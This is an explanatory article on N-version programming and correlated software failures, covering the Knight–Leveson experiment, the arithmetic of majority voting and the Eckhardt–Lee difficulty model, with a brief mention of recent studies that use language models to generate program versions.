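# Correlated failures in N-version programming and the limits of voting among programs

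## How voting among programs is meant to work

N-version programming is a method of making software more reliable. Several teams separately write programs, called "versions", for the same specification. N is the number of versions, often three. All the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the output that most of them give. If one version contains a mistake, the others should outvote it.

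Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the procedure his group developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It starts from one specification, which should state completely what the program must do but not how to do it. Separate teams, which may not talk to one another, then write one version each. They send questions in writing to a coordinating team, which replies to the team that asked or to all of them. Where practical, the teams use different algorithms, programming languages and tools, so that a faulty compiler, for example, cannot put the same error into every version.

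When the system runs, every version receives the same input, and the voter compares their outputs at points set by the specification. The voter allows for harmless differences, such as a small discrepancy between decimal numbers or an extra space in a text. If a majority of the versions agree, the system uses their output. If there is no majority, it falls back on a response its designers chose beforehand. With only two versions, the voter can detect a disagreement but has no majority to resolve it.

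In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended checking a computation by giving it to separate "computers", who were then people, preferably using different methods. The direct model for N-version programming came from hardware. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed a scheme they traced to John von Neumann, in which three identical circuits do the same work and a voting circuit takes the output of any two that agree. They considered a computer with a 37% chance of getting through its operating time without a failure. Dividing it into 60 modules and tripling each one would raise that chance to 95% if the voting circuits never failed.

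In 1975 Avizienis set out to build a software counterpart to hardware redundancy, which he first called "redundant programming". By the late 1970s, he and Liming Chen were calling it N-version programming. The hardware scheme could not carry over unchanged because a copy of a program contains every mistake of the original, so the method needs separate teams to write the versions.

### Faults, failures and independence in a small example

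Suppose the specification asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list, and three people write versions A, B and C. A starts its running maximum at zero. B stops one item before the end of the list. C compares numbers as text, character by character, so 9 ranks above 10. Each of these mistakes in the code is a *fault*.

| List | Correct output | A | B | C | Voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
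| 3, 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| −12, −5 | −5 | 0 | −12 | −5 | no majority |
| 9, 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A *failure* is a wrong output, or no output, on a particular input. C always contains its fault, but it fails on the input 9, 10 and not on the input 3, 8. Judging whether an output is correct requires an *oracle*, which can be a person who reads the list, a table of known answers, or another program that the testers trust. An oracle supplies the column of correct outputs, but a voter in service has no such column.

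On the list 3, 8, only version B fails, and the vote masks its failure. On −12, −5, A and B both fail. This is a *coincident failure*, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. A and B give different wrong outputs, so the voter finds no majority, although C is correct. On 9, 10, B and C fail with the same wrong output, which is an *identical failure*, and the voter returns 9 even though A is correct. B and C have different faults that both happen to produce 9 on this input: B drops the end of the list, and C compares the sizes of numbers incorrectly.

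Two versions fail *independently* if one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that the other fails on it. For example, suppose the inputs are lists of two different whole numbers from −9 to 9, drawn at random. B fails when the second number is larger, which happens on half of the lists. A fails when both numbers are negative, which happens on 4 lists in 19. B fails on exactly half of those lists too, so A and B fail together on 2 lists in 19. They are independent because this equals the product of their separate failure rates, ½ × 4/19.

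A and C do not fail independently. C compares numbers as text, which for one-digit numbers gives the wrong order only when both are negative (it ranks −4 above −2), so C fails on exactly the same lists as A. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 4% of lists, but they both fail on 21%. Their programmers never spoke to each other and made unrelated mistakes, but negative numbers trigger both mistakes. The inputs matter as much as the programs, since neither A nor C fails on lists of positive one-digit numbers.

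### The arithmetic of a three-version unit

A three-version unit takes a majority vote among three versions and fails when at least two of them fail. This definition counts an input without a majority as a failure, even though the voter gives no wrong answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defends this strict definition for critical systems, where there may be no safe state to return to and a missing answer can do as much harm as a wrong one.

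Let each version fail on a randomly chosen input with probability *p*, and let the failures be independent. The probability that A and B fail while C works is then *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Any of three pairs can be the failing one, which gives 3*p*²(1 − *p*). All three versions fail with probability *p*³. Adding the two cases gives

P(unit fails) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), the probability that at least two fail together is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The three-version unit therefore fails on about 3 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single version. With five such versions, at least three would have to fail together, which happens on about one input in a hundred million. The gain depends on starting with good versions. At *p* = 0.5 a three-version unit is no better than a single version,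 and at higher values it is worse, as Lyons and Vanderkulk had already noted for circuits.

The formula is most attractive where failures must be too rare to measure, because by assuming independence it lets engineers calculate the voted unit's failure rate from the rates of single versions, which they can test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. A single version then fails about every twelve days, often enough for testers to observe. If the versions fail independently, the voted unit has roughly a one in a hundred million chance of failing in any given hour. Testers would have to wait some 10,000 years on average to see it fail.

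Without independence, the same measurements only loosely limit how often the unit can fail. Three versions with *p* = 0.001 have 3,000 failures between them per million inputs. If these never overlap, the unit never fails. If all three versions always fail on the same inputs, the unit fails 1,000 times, as often as a single version. If the failures always fall in pairs, the unit fails 1,500 times, which makes it less reliable than a single version.

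### Why independence seemed plausible

There is a physical argument for assuming that hardware components fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee explain that hardware designers assume their components share no design faults and fail mainly because each one degrades separately. Butler and Finelli find the assumption reasonable for components with separate cases, separate power supplies, and electrical isolation and shielding. Even then, the assumption can be wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

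Software faults come from human reasoning rather than wear, so measures such as separate power supplies cannot make them independent. Isolation rules keep the teams apart, but all of them read the same specification and work on the same problem. Avizienis recognised that gaps and ambiguities in a specification can push otherwise independent teams towards related faults. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone on a hard intellectual problem tend to make the same mistakes, for example at boundary conditions, and went on to test the assumption that versions fail independently, using 27 versions.

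The case for the method therefore rested on what Avizienis and Chen called their "fundamental conjecture". In its early wording, which Avizienis repeats, the conjecture was that "independence of programming efforts will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". By 1985 he was writing of similar errors that occur in two or more versions at the same comparison point. The later wording fits the purpose better because a voter compares only outputs, and versions B and C above can outvote a correct program without having a fault in common.

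Neither wording contains a number. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, object that nobody can test a phrase like "low probability", whereas independence has an exact meaning. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, separates the assumption that separate development produces different faults from a much stronger one. The stronger assumption is that the probability of two versions failing together equals the product of their individual failure probabilities. The figure of 3 in a million depends on this stronger assumption. Suppose each pair of versions fails together on 10 inputs in a million instead of the 1 that independence predicts. Most people would still call that a low probability, but the unit would fail up to ten times as often as the formula predicts.

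### Hoped-for savings, early uses and the return of the question

Advocates also expected N-version programming to save money. If voting made the system reliable, each version could be less reliable than a program that had to work alone, and so cheaper to write. One proposal that Knight and Leveson cite was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. In 1984 Avizienis suggested combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification and validation, to lower cost while raising reliability. Testers could also avoid working out correct outputs by hand if they ran two versions on many inputs and accepted every output on which the versions agreed, a practice now known as comparison testing. This was a considerable attraction for real-time software, where correct outputs are expensive to determine. But identical failures do the most direct damage in comparison testing,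 since a tester who had only versions B and C would see them agree on 9, 10 and accept the wrong output.

Two early industrial uses of the idea compared the outputs of two programs without taking a vote. On the Airbus A310, two microprocessors ran different programs for the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a preset delay if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, where Rail UK dates the world's first computer-based interlocking to 1978, and a disagreement turned the signals red. Backup procedures could land the aircraft and a red signal stops a train, so even if both programs failed at once, the result would be safe as long as their outputs clearly differed. Only matching errors would go undetected. A system that has to keep producing answers can't protect itself by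 shutting down or stopping when its programs disagree.

N-version programming was little used outside safety-critical work, largely because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions at around N times that of one. *Jas* (2026) says the method was abandoned in practice because of this cost and the experimental evidence that separately written programs often fail in the same way.

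Language models can generate code from a written description, which has removed most of the expense of producing multiple versions. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, could request up to 2,000 programs from a single model. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, note that it is now easy to vary the model, the programming language and the coding agent (the software through which a model writes, runs and corrects code), whereas the older method required recruiting another team.

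The independence formula is still the benchmark for voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calculates the gain that majority voting among three or five programs would bring if they failed independently, and then measures how much of that gain voting delivers. Making versions cheaper to produce does not by itself make their failures independent. Ron and colleagues tested whether versions written separately by coding agents fail independently, as Knight and Leveson had done with versions written by human programmers.

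## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the faults behind it

Several groups had built N-version systems before 1984, and some had found mistakes shared by more than one version. Kelly and Avizienis counted 21 related faults in an experiment at UCLA, and J. R. Taylor reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. Nobody had compared such findings with what chance would produce. Two of the earlier experiments relied on comparison testing, which cannot reveal identical failures. Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test statistically whether separately written versions fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent.

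To test whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson needed many versions, a very large number of inputs (because good programs seldom fail) and an oracle that could check the output for every input without human help. Students in senior and graduate computer science classes wrote the versions, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine.

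### The launch interceptor problem

All 27 students worked from the same specification, which described a small part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The problem originally came from an aerospace company. Each program receives up to 100 two-dimensional points representing radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

The decision depends on 15 conditions, most of them geometric. Condition 1 holds if two consecutive points lie farther apart than a given length. Condition 2 holds if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 3 concerns the angle that three consecutive points form, and condition 7 concerns the distance of points from a line. Several later conditions repeat earlier ones for points separated by a gap in the list. The lengths, radii and gaps are inputs and change from case to case.

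The program then combines the conditions in pairs. For each pair, a table in the input contains AND, OR or "not used". If the entry for conditions 1 and 2 is AND and only condition 2 holds, the combined result is false, but with OR it would be true. An unused pair always counts as true. Other inputs mark which conditions matter in a given run. The program gives the launch signal only if, for every condition that matters, all the combined results in its row of the table are true.

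For each case, a version produces 241 true-or-false values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15 values and the launch decision. Only the launch decision is a real output of the system, but Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 values was wrong or if the program crashed, for example by trying to take the square root of a negative number. A version could therefore fail on a case and still reach the right launch decision. The experiment also counted a coincident failure whenever two or more versions failed on the same case, even if their errors were in quite different places.

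The Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a study with three versions and had run into ambiguities in its specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. In the earlier study, programs that did equivalent calculations in a different order also got slightly different decimals and appeared to disagree. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits, and told them to use it for every comparison of decimal numbers. One of the shared faults described below depends on this function.

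Knight and Leveson printed the whole specification with their paper, which let others repeat the experiment. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to various language models, according to Shape of Code.

### How the students wrote the versions and how the experimenters tested them

The students wrote in Pascal, chose their own algorithms and working methods, and could consult any reference book. As in the UCLA procedure, they could not discuss the project with one another and had to send their questions in writing. According to their work logs, they averaged about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 hours on design and 27 hours on debugging. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degree courses, though two had more than five years.

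Each student received 15 sample cases with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each version. If all versions had shared one set, a single case could have exposed the same fault in every version that contained it. The students would then have repaired the shared faults that the experimenters wanted to study.

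An acceptance test of 200 cases could easily miss infrequent failures. If the acceptance cases resembled the later ones, a version that failed on one input in a thousand would have had about an 82% chance of passing. Critics later objected to the size of the test. Knight and Leveson considered it realistic because each case represents an unusual event on the radar, and producing 200 such events to test a real tracking program would be expensive.

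After the programs passed acceptance testing, Knight and Leveson simulated the program's working life with one million randomly generated cases. They explain in their reply to critics that the cases followed a usage distribution that staff at Boeing considered realistic. If an unusual event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of service. Fifteen computers at the University of Virginia and NASA's Langley Research Center ran the cases between May and September 1984.

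The oracle was a twenty-eighth program, which the experimenters called the gold program. It came from the Research Triangle Institute study, where it had already run on several million cases. A team at Virginia translated it from Fortran into Pascal and then reviewed it closely. If the gold program and all 27 versions shared a mistake, nobody would have seen it, and the true number of coincident failures would be higher than recorded.

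A mistake in the gold program alone would instead inflate the number of coincident failures, because every correct version would appear to fail on the same case. This is unlikely, because six versions matched the gold program on all 241 values in all one million cases, and at least 19 of the 27 versions matched it on every case. Any wrong answer from the gold program would therefore also have been given by at least 19 versions.

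### How often the versions failed, alone and together

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Knight and Leveson recorded no failures for six of them, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 cases, a little under 1%. Before the results were known, 21 of the students had estimated the reliability of their own programs at 75% to 100%. Most of the programs did better than estimated.

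But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases.

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Even if the 27 versions failed independently, some of their nearly 19,000 failures would fall on the same test cases by chance. The count of 1,255 is therefore evidence against independence only if it exceeds the number expected by chance.

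The calculation begins with the failure rate of each version, *p*₁ for version 1, *p*₂ for version 2 and so on, which the million cases supply directly. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given case is the product of their separate chances of success:

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

To get the probability that version 1 fails and all the others succeed, one takes the same product and replaces the factor (1 − *p*₁) by *p*₁, which gives P₀ × *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁). Doing this for each version in turn and adding the results gives the probability that exactly one version fails:

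P₁ = P₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more fail together:

Pmore = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Knight and Leveson did not print the number of coincident cases that these formulas predict, but their table of failures by version implies about 127 in a million. The test statistic they printed implies 126. The next table compares the prediction with the observed results. The observed figures for no failure and for exactly one failure are also calculated, from the paper's counts of single and multiple failures.

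| Outcome of a case | Predicted under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| No version fails | about 981,200 | 983,539 |
| Exactly one version fails | about 18,700 | 15,206 |
| Two or more versions fail | about 127 | 1,255 |

Coincident failures were about ten times as frequent as independence predicts. Cases with no failure were also slightly more frequent than predicted, because the total number of failures is the same in both columns, and when more of them fall on the same cases, more cases have none. About one failure in five occurred on a case where another version also failed, compared with about one in 75 under independence.

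The last step is to ask whether chance could turn 127 into 1,255. With *n* cases and independent failures, the number of coincident cases, K, follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution that describes the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is *n*Pmore, and for large *n* it is close to a normal curve. The statistic

z = (K − *n*Pmore) / √(*n*Pmore(1 − Pmore))

measures how far the observed count lies from the mean, in standard deviations. One standard deviation here is about 11 cases. For a test at the 99% level z has to exceed 2.33, so a count of a little over 150 would have been enough to reject independence. Knight and Leveson obtained z = 100.51.

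The model also assumes that a given version is equally likely to fail on every case. Knight and Leveson defended this assumption by arguing that the cases were random and that nobody knew beforehand where the faults were. This left independence as the only part of the model that could be wrong, and they rejected it.

A z value of 100 rules out chance, but it does not measure how strongly the failures depend on one another, because z also grows with the number of cases. If the experimenters had stopped after 100,000 cases with the same proportions, z would have been about 32, even though the versions would have been just as dependent. The tenfold excess over the prediction better indicates the size of the effect.

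### Failures that crossed the two universities

Versions might fail together because students at one university attend the same lectures and pick up the same bad habits. If so, Virginia versions should fail together with other Virginia versions, and seldom with Irvine versions. Knight and Leveson therefore counted the coincident failures for every pair of one Virginia version and one Irvine version. The table below gives the counts for some of these pairs, along with the number expected if the two versions failed independently, calculated from each version's failures.

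| Virginia version (its failures) | Irvine version (its failures) | Predicted together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (71) | 12 (427) | 0.03 | 71 |
| 7 (71) | 14 (1,368) | 0.1 | 71 |
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 (2,297) | 20 (936) | 2 | 325 |
| 3 (2,297) | 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 11 | 15 |
| 9 (53) | 24 (260) | 0.01 | 0 |

Version 20, from Irvine, failed every time version 8, from Virginia, failed. Version 7 failed on 71 cases, and versions 12 and 14 both failed on all of them too. A three-version unit made up of 7, 12 and 14 would have failed on at least those 71 cases, so it could not have been more reliable than version 7 alone.

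The dependence varied widely between pairs of versions, which an average over all 27 hides. Versions 6 and 22 failed together about as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and none of version 24's 260 failures coincided with a failure of a Virginia version. In some other pairs, one version's failures were a subset of the other's.

In their later reply, Knight and Leveson state that all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. Differences in professional experience did not prevent correlated failures either. One Irvine student with more than ten years of scientific programming experience wrote a version with faults that caused failures correlated with those in the version by a Virginia student who had never programmed professionally. The participant with the most real-time systems experience, who had worked at the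 Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a version that shared several faults with other versions.

### Shared faults and private slips

The statistical test uses only the outputs of the programs. Knight and Leveson pointed out that, for somebody relying on a vote, it does not matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. To explain the result, they had to examine the code. They located 45 faults and wrote a correction for each one, which they could switch on and off separately. If a student made the same mistake in two similar launch conditions, Knight and Leveson counted it as two faults.

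The number of faults in a version poorly predicted how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

One fault that was not correlated between versions was a familiar programming mistake. A function in one version had several paths through it, and on one of them the student forgot to assign the result. Whenever the program took that path, the function returned whatever was in that part of the computer's memory. The leftover value was sometimes acceptable, and the version failed on 607 of the million cases.

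Another student mistyped one index when passing the coordinates of three points to a function. The arguments should have been x[i], y[i], x[j], y[j], x[k], y[k], but the fourth was y[i], so the second point got the first point's y-coordinate. This fault caused 1,297 failures, and Knight and Leveson were surprised that it did not cause far more in a program that does little except handle arrays of points. One likely reason is that the results are only true or false, and moving a point often changes an area or an angle without pushing that value across the threshold.

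The correlated faults were more obscure. In one case, four of the 27 students compared cosines where the specification called for comparing angles. They did this because the cosine of an angle is usually easier to calculate than the angle itself, and between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. The method would be correct with unlimited precision, but not when the comparison is limited to six digits, because near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes when the angle does.

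Condition 3, for example, holds if three consecutive points form an angle that differs from a straight line, π radians, by more than a given tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, which the specification permits, and the angle is 3.14109 radians (about 179.97 degrees), the condition holds, because the angle is smaller than π (3.14159) when both are compared to six digits. But the cosine of the angle is about −0.9999999, which rounds to −1 at six digits, the same as the cosine of π. A program that compares cosines therefore finds a straight line and reports that the condition does not hold.

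The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Borderline cases are sensitive to the exact order of a calculation, which may be why programs with the same misconception mostly failed on different inputs. Eight shared failures are still far more than independence predicts. Even if all four versions had failed 206 times, chance would have produced a shared failure only about once in every four such experiments.

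The second shared fault was in how programs determined whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to take one of the points as a vertex and find the angle between the directions to the other two. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a line. From (0, 0), the other two points are in the same direction, so the angle is 0. From (1, 0), they are in opposite directions, so the angle is 180 degrees. More than one student tested for an angle of 0 but forgot to test for 180 degrees.

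This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another only 37 times. The counts differed because the two students had built different algorithms around the same incomplete test. But the first version also failed on all 37 cases where the second did. If failures at those rates were independent, the two versions would fail on the same case only about once in a hundred runs of the whole experiment.

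Counting the faults that versions share does not show how often they fail together, which has to be measured by running the programs. Four versions contained the cosine fault, but it seldom made them fail together. The missing 180-degree case caused fewer failures in the second version that had it than the cosine fault caused in any of its four, but the first version also failed every time the second did.

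Knight and Leveson attributed the first of these faults to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. Neither fault came from the specification. Isolation rules could not have prevented them, because the students had shared nothing with each other.

### Different mistakes that fail on the same inputs

In many cases, the experimenters found versions that failed together because of faults with nothing obvious in common, sometimes in entirely different parts of the program. These failures were harder to explain than those caused by the same mistake in two programs, and Knight and Leveson admit in their reply that they were puzzled at first.

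*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced each version's failures to the faults that caused them and found two sources of correlation. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, as with the missing 180-degree case, and the researchers took this as a sign that some parts of the problem are harder than others. In other cases the logical errors appeared to be different, but the failures were still correlated. The researchers attributed these correlated failures to special cases in the input space, which are kinds of input that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once.

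An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two versions, P and Q, receive a case containing the consecutive points (2, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 1), where the third repeats the first.

P fails in condition 7, where it has to calculate the distance from the middle point to the line joining the other two. The usual formula divides by the distance between those two points, which is zero here because they are the same point. The specification requires the program to measure from the repeated point instead, which gives a distance of 5, but P's author overlooked this rule.

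Q handles condition 7 correctly but fails in condition 2, which requires the smallest circle containing all three points. Q treats obtuse triangles separately. For all others, it uses the circle through the three corners, whose radius is the product of the three sides divided by four times the area. The sides here are 5, 5 and 0, which Q does not classify as an obtuse triangle. The area is zero, so Q divides by zero and also fails. The correct radius is 2.5.

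The two faults are unrelated and occur in code for different conditions, but both programs fail when a point is repeated, just as versions A and C failed on negative numbers in the earlier example.

Knight and Leveson eventually explained such faults in terms of the path a program takes, the sequence of statements it executes on a particular input. They attributed the relationship between the faults to the function each program computes along that path, not to the individual faulty statements. On the repeated point, P and Q each follow a path that their programmers wrote with ordinary points in mind. The two paths are alike in that neither computes the right result for this kind of input.

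Work on the same programs supports the idea that their failures cluster around narrow special cases. Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987) describes how he and Paul Ammann mapped some of the regions in which a fault causes failure. They began with a set of radar points, varied two of the coordinates in small steps while holding the rest fixed, and marked every position at which the program gave a wrong result. The marks formed patches with no correct results inside them. The patches differed so much in size that steps of 0.2 were fine enough to draw the patch for one fault, while another required steps of one millionth.

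Ammann and Knight then took inputs on which a program failed and moved every radar point a tiny distance in a random direction. For one fault, a shift of 0.01 on a plane where coordinates run from −40 to 40 usually made the program work again. This fault was numbered 8.1, so it presumably belonged to version 8, and every failure of version 8 coincided with a failure of version 20. Such inputs fit the term "special case", because they cause failure only when their points are in almost exactly the right position. The same shift helped much less for another fault, so not every failure in the experiment fits this description.

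How the experimenters generated the inputs probably affected how often such cases came up. Knight mentions that they rounded all radar coordinates to the nearest 0.1. Rounding makes points coincide or line up exactly more often. With a different distribution of inputs, the same 27 programs would have had a different number of coincident failures.

*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a later study of 20 programs from a separate experiment, also found that both conceptually related and conceptually unrelated errors can make programs fail together. The unrelated errors are harder for N-version programming to deal with. A project could try to warn its teams about known misconceptions, but it cannot easily warn them about every kind of input that some part of a program might mishandle.

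Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. Prokop, in a NASA paper on software errors in aerospace, quotes them as saying this about using different programming languages. This bears on the advice that teams should work in different languages, as they did at UCLA. However, all 27 versions in the Knight–Leveson experiment were in Pascal, so it could not compare languages, and the conclusion was a judgement from the nature of the faults. That judgement is easy to accept for the missing 180-degree case, which a student could omit in any language. It is less clear for the forgotten function result, which a stricter compiler would have caught, but that fault was not one of the correlated ones.

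### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem they studied. They stressed that the result depended on the application and might not extend to other programs, and they called for further experiments. The versions were also short, while real systems can run to millions of lines and have many faults in the connections between their parts. They therefore applied their result only to duplicating small pieces of a large system. They thought this was the most likely use of the method anyway, because few projects could afford to write all of their software three times.

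Knight and Leveson claimed that a voted system may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts. They did not conclude that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. Knight (1986), in *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software*, states that their experiment included no attempt to measure the improvement.

Knight and Leveson changed their practical advice slightly between drafts. In the preprint, they advise against using N-version programming in crucial systems, where failure could endanger lives, until more evidence is available. In the version published in 1986, which they quote in their reply, the advice applies only if the system's reliability analysis assumed independent failures. The published version is easier to defend because the experiment tested that assumption and did not compare N-version programming with other ways of making software safe.

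Knight and Leveson were more tentative about why so many of the faults were common to several programs. One possible explanation was their original suspicion that different people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Questionnaires gave this some support, because the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most difficulty.

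Another possibility was that programmers also make many mistakes that others don't share, but compilers and tests remove most of these and leave the common misconceptions behind. The figures for individual faults are compatible with this. The wrong-index fault, which caused 1,297 failures in a million cases, has about a 23% chance of showing up in 200 random tests, while the fault that caused 37 failures has less than a 1% chance. If common misconceptions tend to concern rare inputs, ordinary testing will make the surviving faults of different versions more alike. However, four examples out of 45 faults are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation.

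The experimenters considered a flawed specification as a third explanation but rejected it for this experiment. The specification had already been used in one study and carefully revised, and they believed none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or omission in it.

If separate teams do not produce sufficiently different failures by chance, a project might try to create the differences deliberately. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers analyse how components could fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than relying on independent design to remove common faults. Software might need an equivalent technique, though Knight and Leveson expected it to be difficult. They also left open the simpler remedy of using more versions. This might still give a system the reliability it needs, provided that its designers predicted that reliability from Eckhardt and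 Lee's newly published coincident-error model instead of multiplying failure rates as if the versions failed independently.

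## Why separate writing does not give independent failures: the probability model

Programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers have had no contact. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in January 1985 with a model that requires only that some inputs be harder to handle correctly than others. It makes no assumption about the kinds of mistakes programmers make. One would expect an excess like Knight and Leveson's 1,255 coincident failures if some radar cases are much harder than the rest.

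### Two random draws

A finished version either always fails or always succeeds on a given input, but before a team starts work, nobody knows which program it will write. Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a version as a random draw from all the versions that programmers might write for the specification. The programmers can be a real group, or the same project can be imagined running many times. In this model, separate development means that each version is a separate draw whose outcome does not affect the others.

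The model also treats the input as a random draw from the usage distribution, which gives each input's probability of occurring. It assumes that successive inputs are independent.

The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn at random fails on input x. If 3% of the versions in the population fail on x, then θ(x) = 0.03. An input can be both very difficult and very rare, because θ(x) does not depend on how often x occurs.

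Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate the model with an invented population of four versions and five inputs.

| Version | Chance of being written | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | | fails | | fails | |
| 2 | 0.2 | | | fails | fails | |
| 3 | 0.4 | | | fails | fails | |
| 4 | 0.3 | | | | | fails |
| Difficulty θ(x) | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
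| Probability of the input | | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |

Versions 2 and 3 fail on x₃, so its difficulty is θ(x₃) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The probability *p* that a randomly drawn version fails on a randomly drawn input is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's difficulty times its probability. In this example *p* is 0.0058, all of it from four inputs that make up 1% of use.

### Where the variance comes from

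Suppose two teams separately write one version each, and both versions receive the same known input x. Each version fails on x with probability θ(x). Because the versions were written separately, their failures on x are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

In use, nobody knows beforehand which input will come. The probability that both versions fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over the usage distribution, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average of θ is *p*, so

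P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ).

Independence would give *p*² alone. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Separately written versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard.

In the five-input example, both versions fail with probability 0.0037, about 110 times *p*², which is 0.000034. If one version has just failed on an unknown input, the chance that a second version also fails on it is 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%. Before the first failure it was 0.58%. The chance rises because the first failure shows that the input was not x₁, on which every version succeeds, and not because it affects the second version.

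Eckhardt and Lee compare two separately written versions to two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Somebody picks one of the two conditions with equal probability and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26. It is higher because the coins share a condition, just as two versions share an input, even though neither coin influences the other.

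In this model, a low failure rate is not evidence that versions fail independently. Using the formula 3*p*² − 2*p*³ with *p* = 0.001 assumes that every input, even a trivial one, makes one version in a thousand fail. It is much more likely that all versions handle most inputs correctly and that failures are concentrated on a few hard ones, in which case the variance of the failure probability across inputs cannot be zero.

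Knight and Leveson's counts give a rough idea of how much the variance matters. Their million test cases contain 4,550 failing pairs, where a case on which four versions fail counts as six pairs. The 27 versions form 351 pairs, so two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 cases in a million. The square of the average failure rate is about 0.5 in a million, so if the 27 versions count as a random sample, nearly all of the pairs' joint failures came from the variance term.

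### What voting does on easy and hard inputs

For a majority vote among N versions, with N odd, Eckhardt and Lee apply the usual formula to each input separately and then take the average. On input x, exactly *k* of the N versions fail with probability C(N, *k*) θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* they are. The unit fails if *k* is at least *m* = (N + 1)/2. Its failure probability is therefore

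P_N = E[ Σ C(N, *k*) θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], with *k* running from *m* to N.

For a three-version unit this becomes E[3θ² − 2θ³]. The independence formula is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which uses the average difficulty, *p*, instead of averaging the expression over the separate difficulties. In the five-input example it gives a failure probability of 0.0001 for a three-version unit. The correct figure is about 0.0063, slightly worse than the 0.0058 for a single version.

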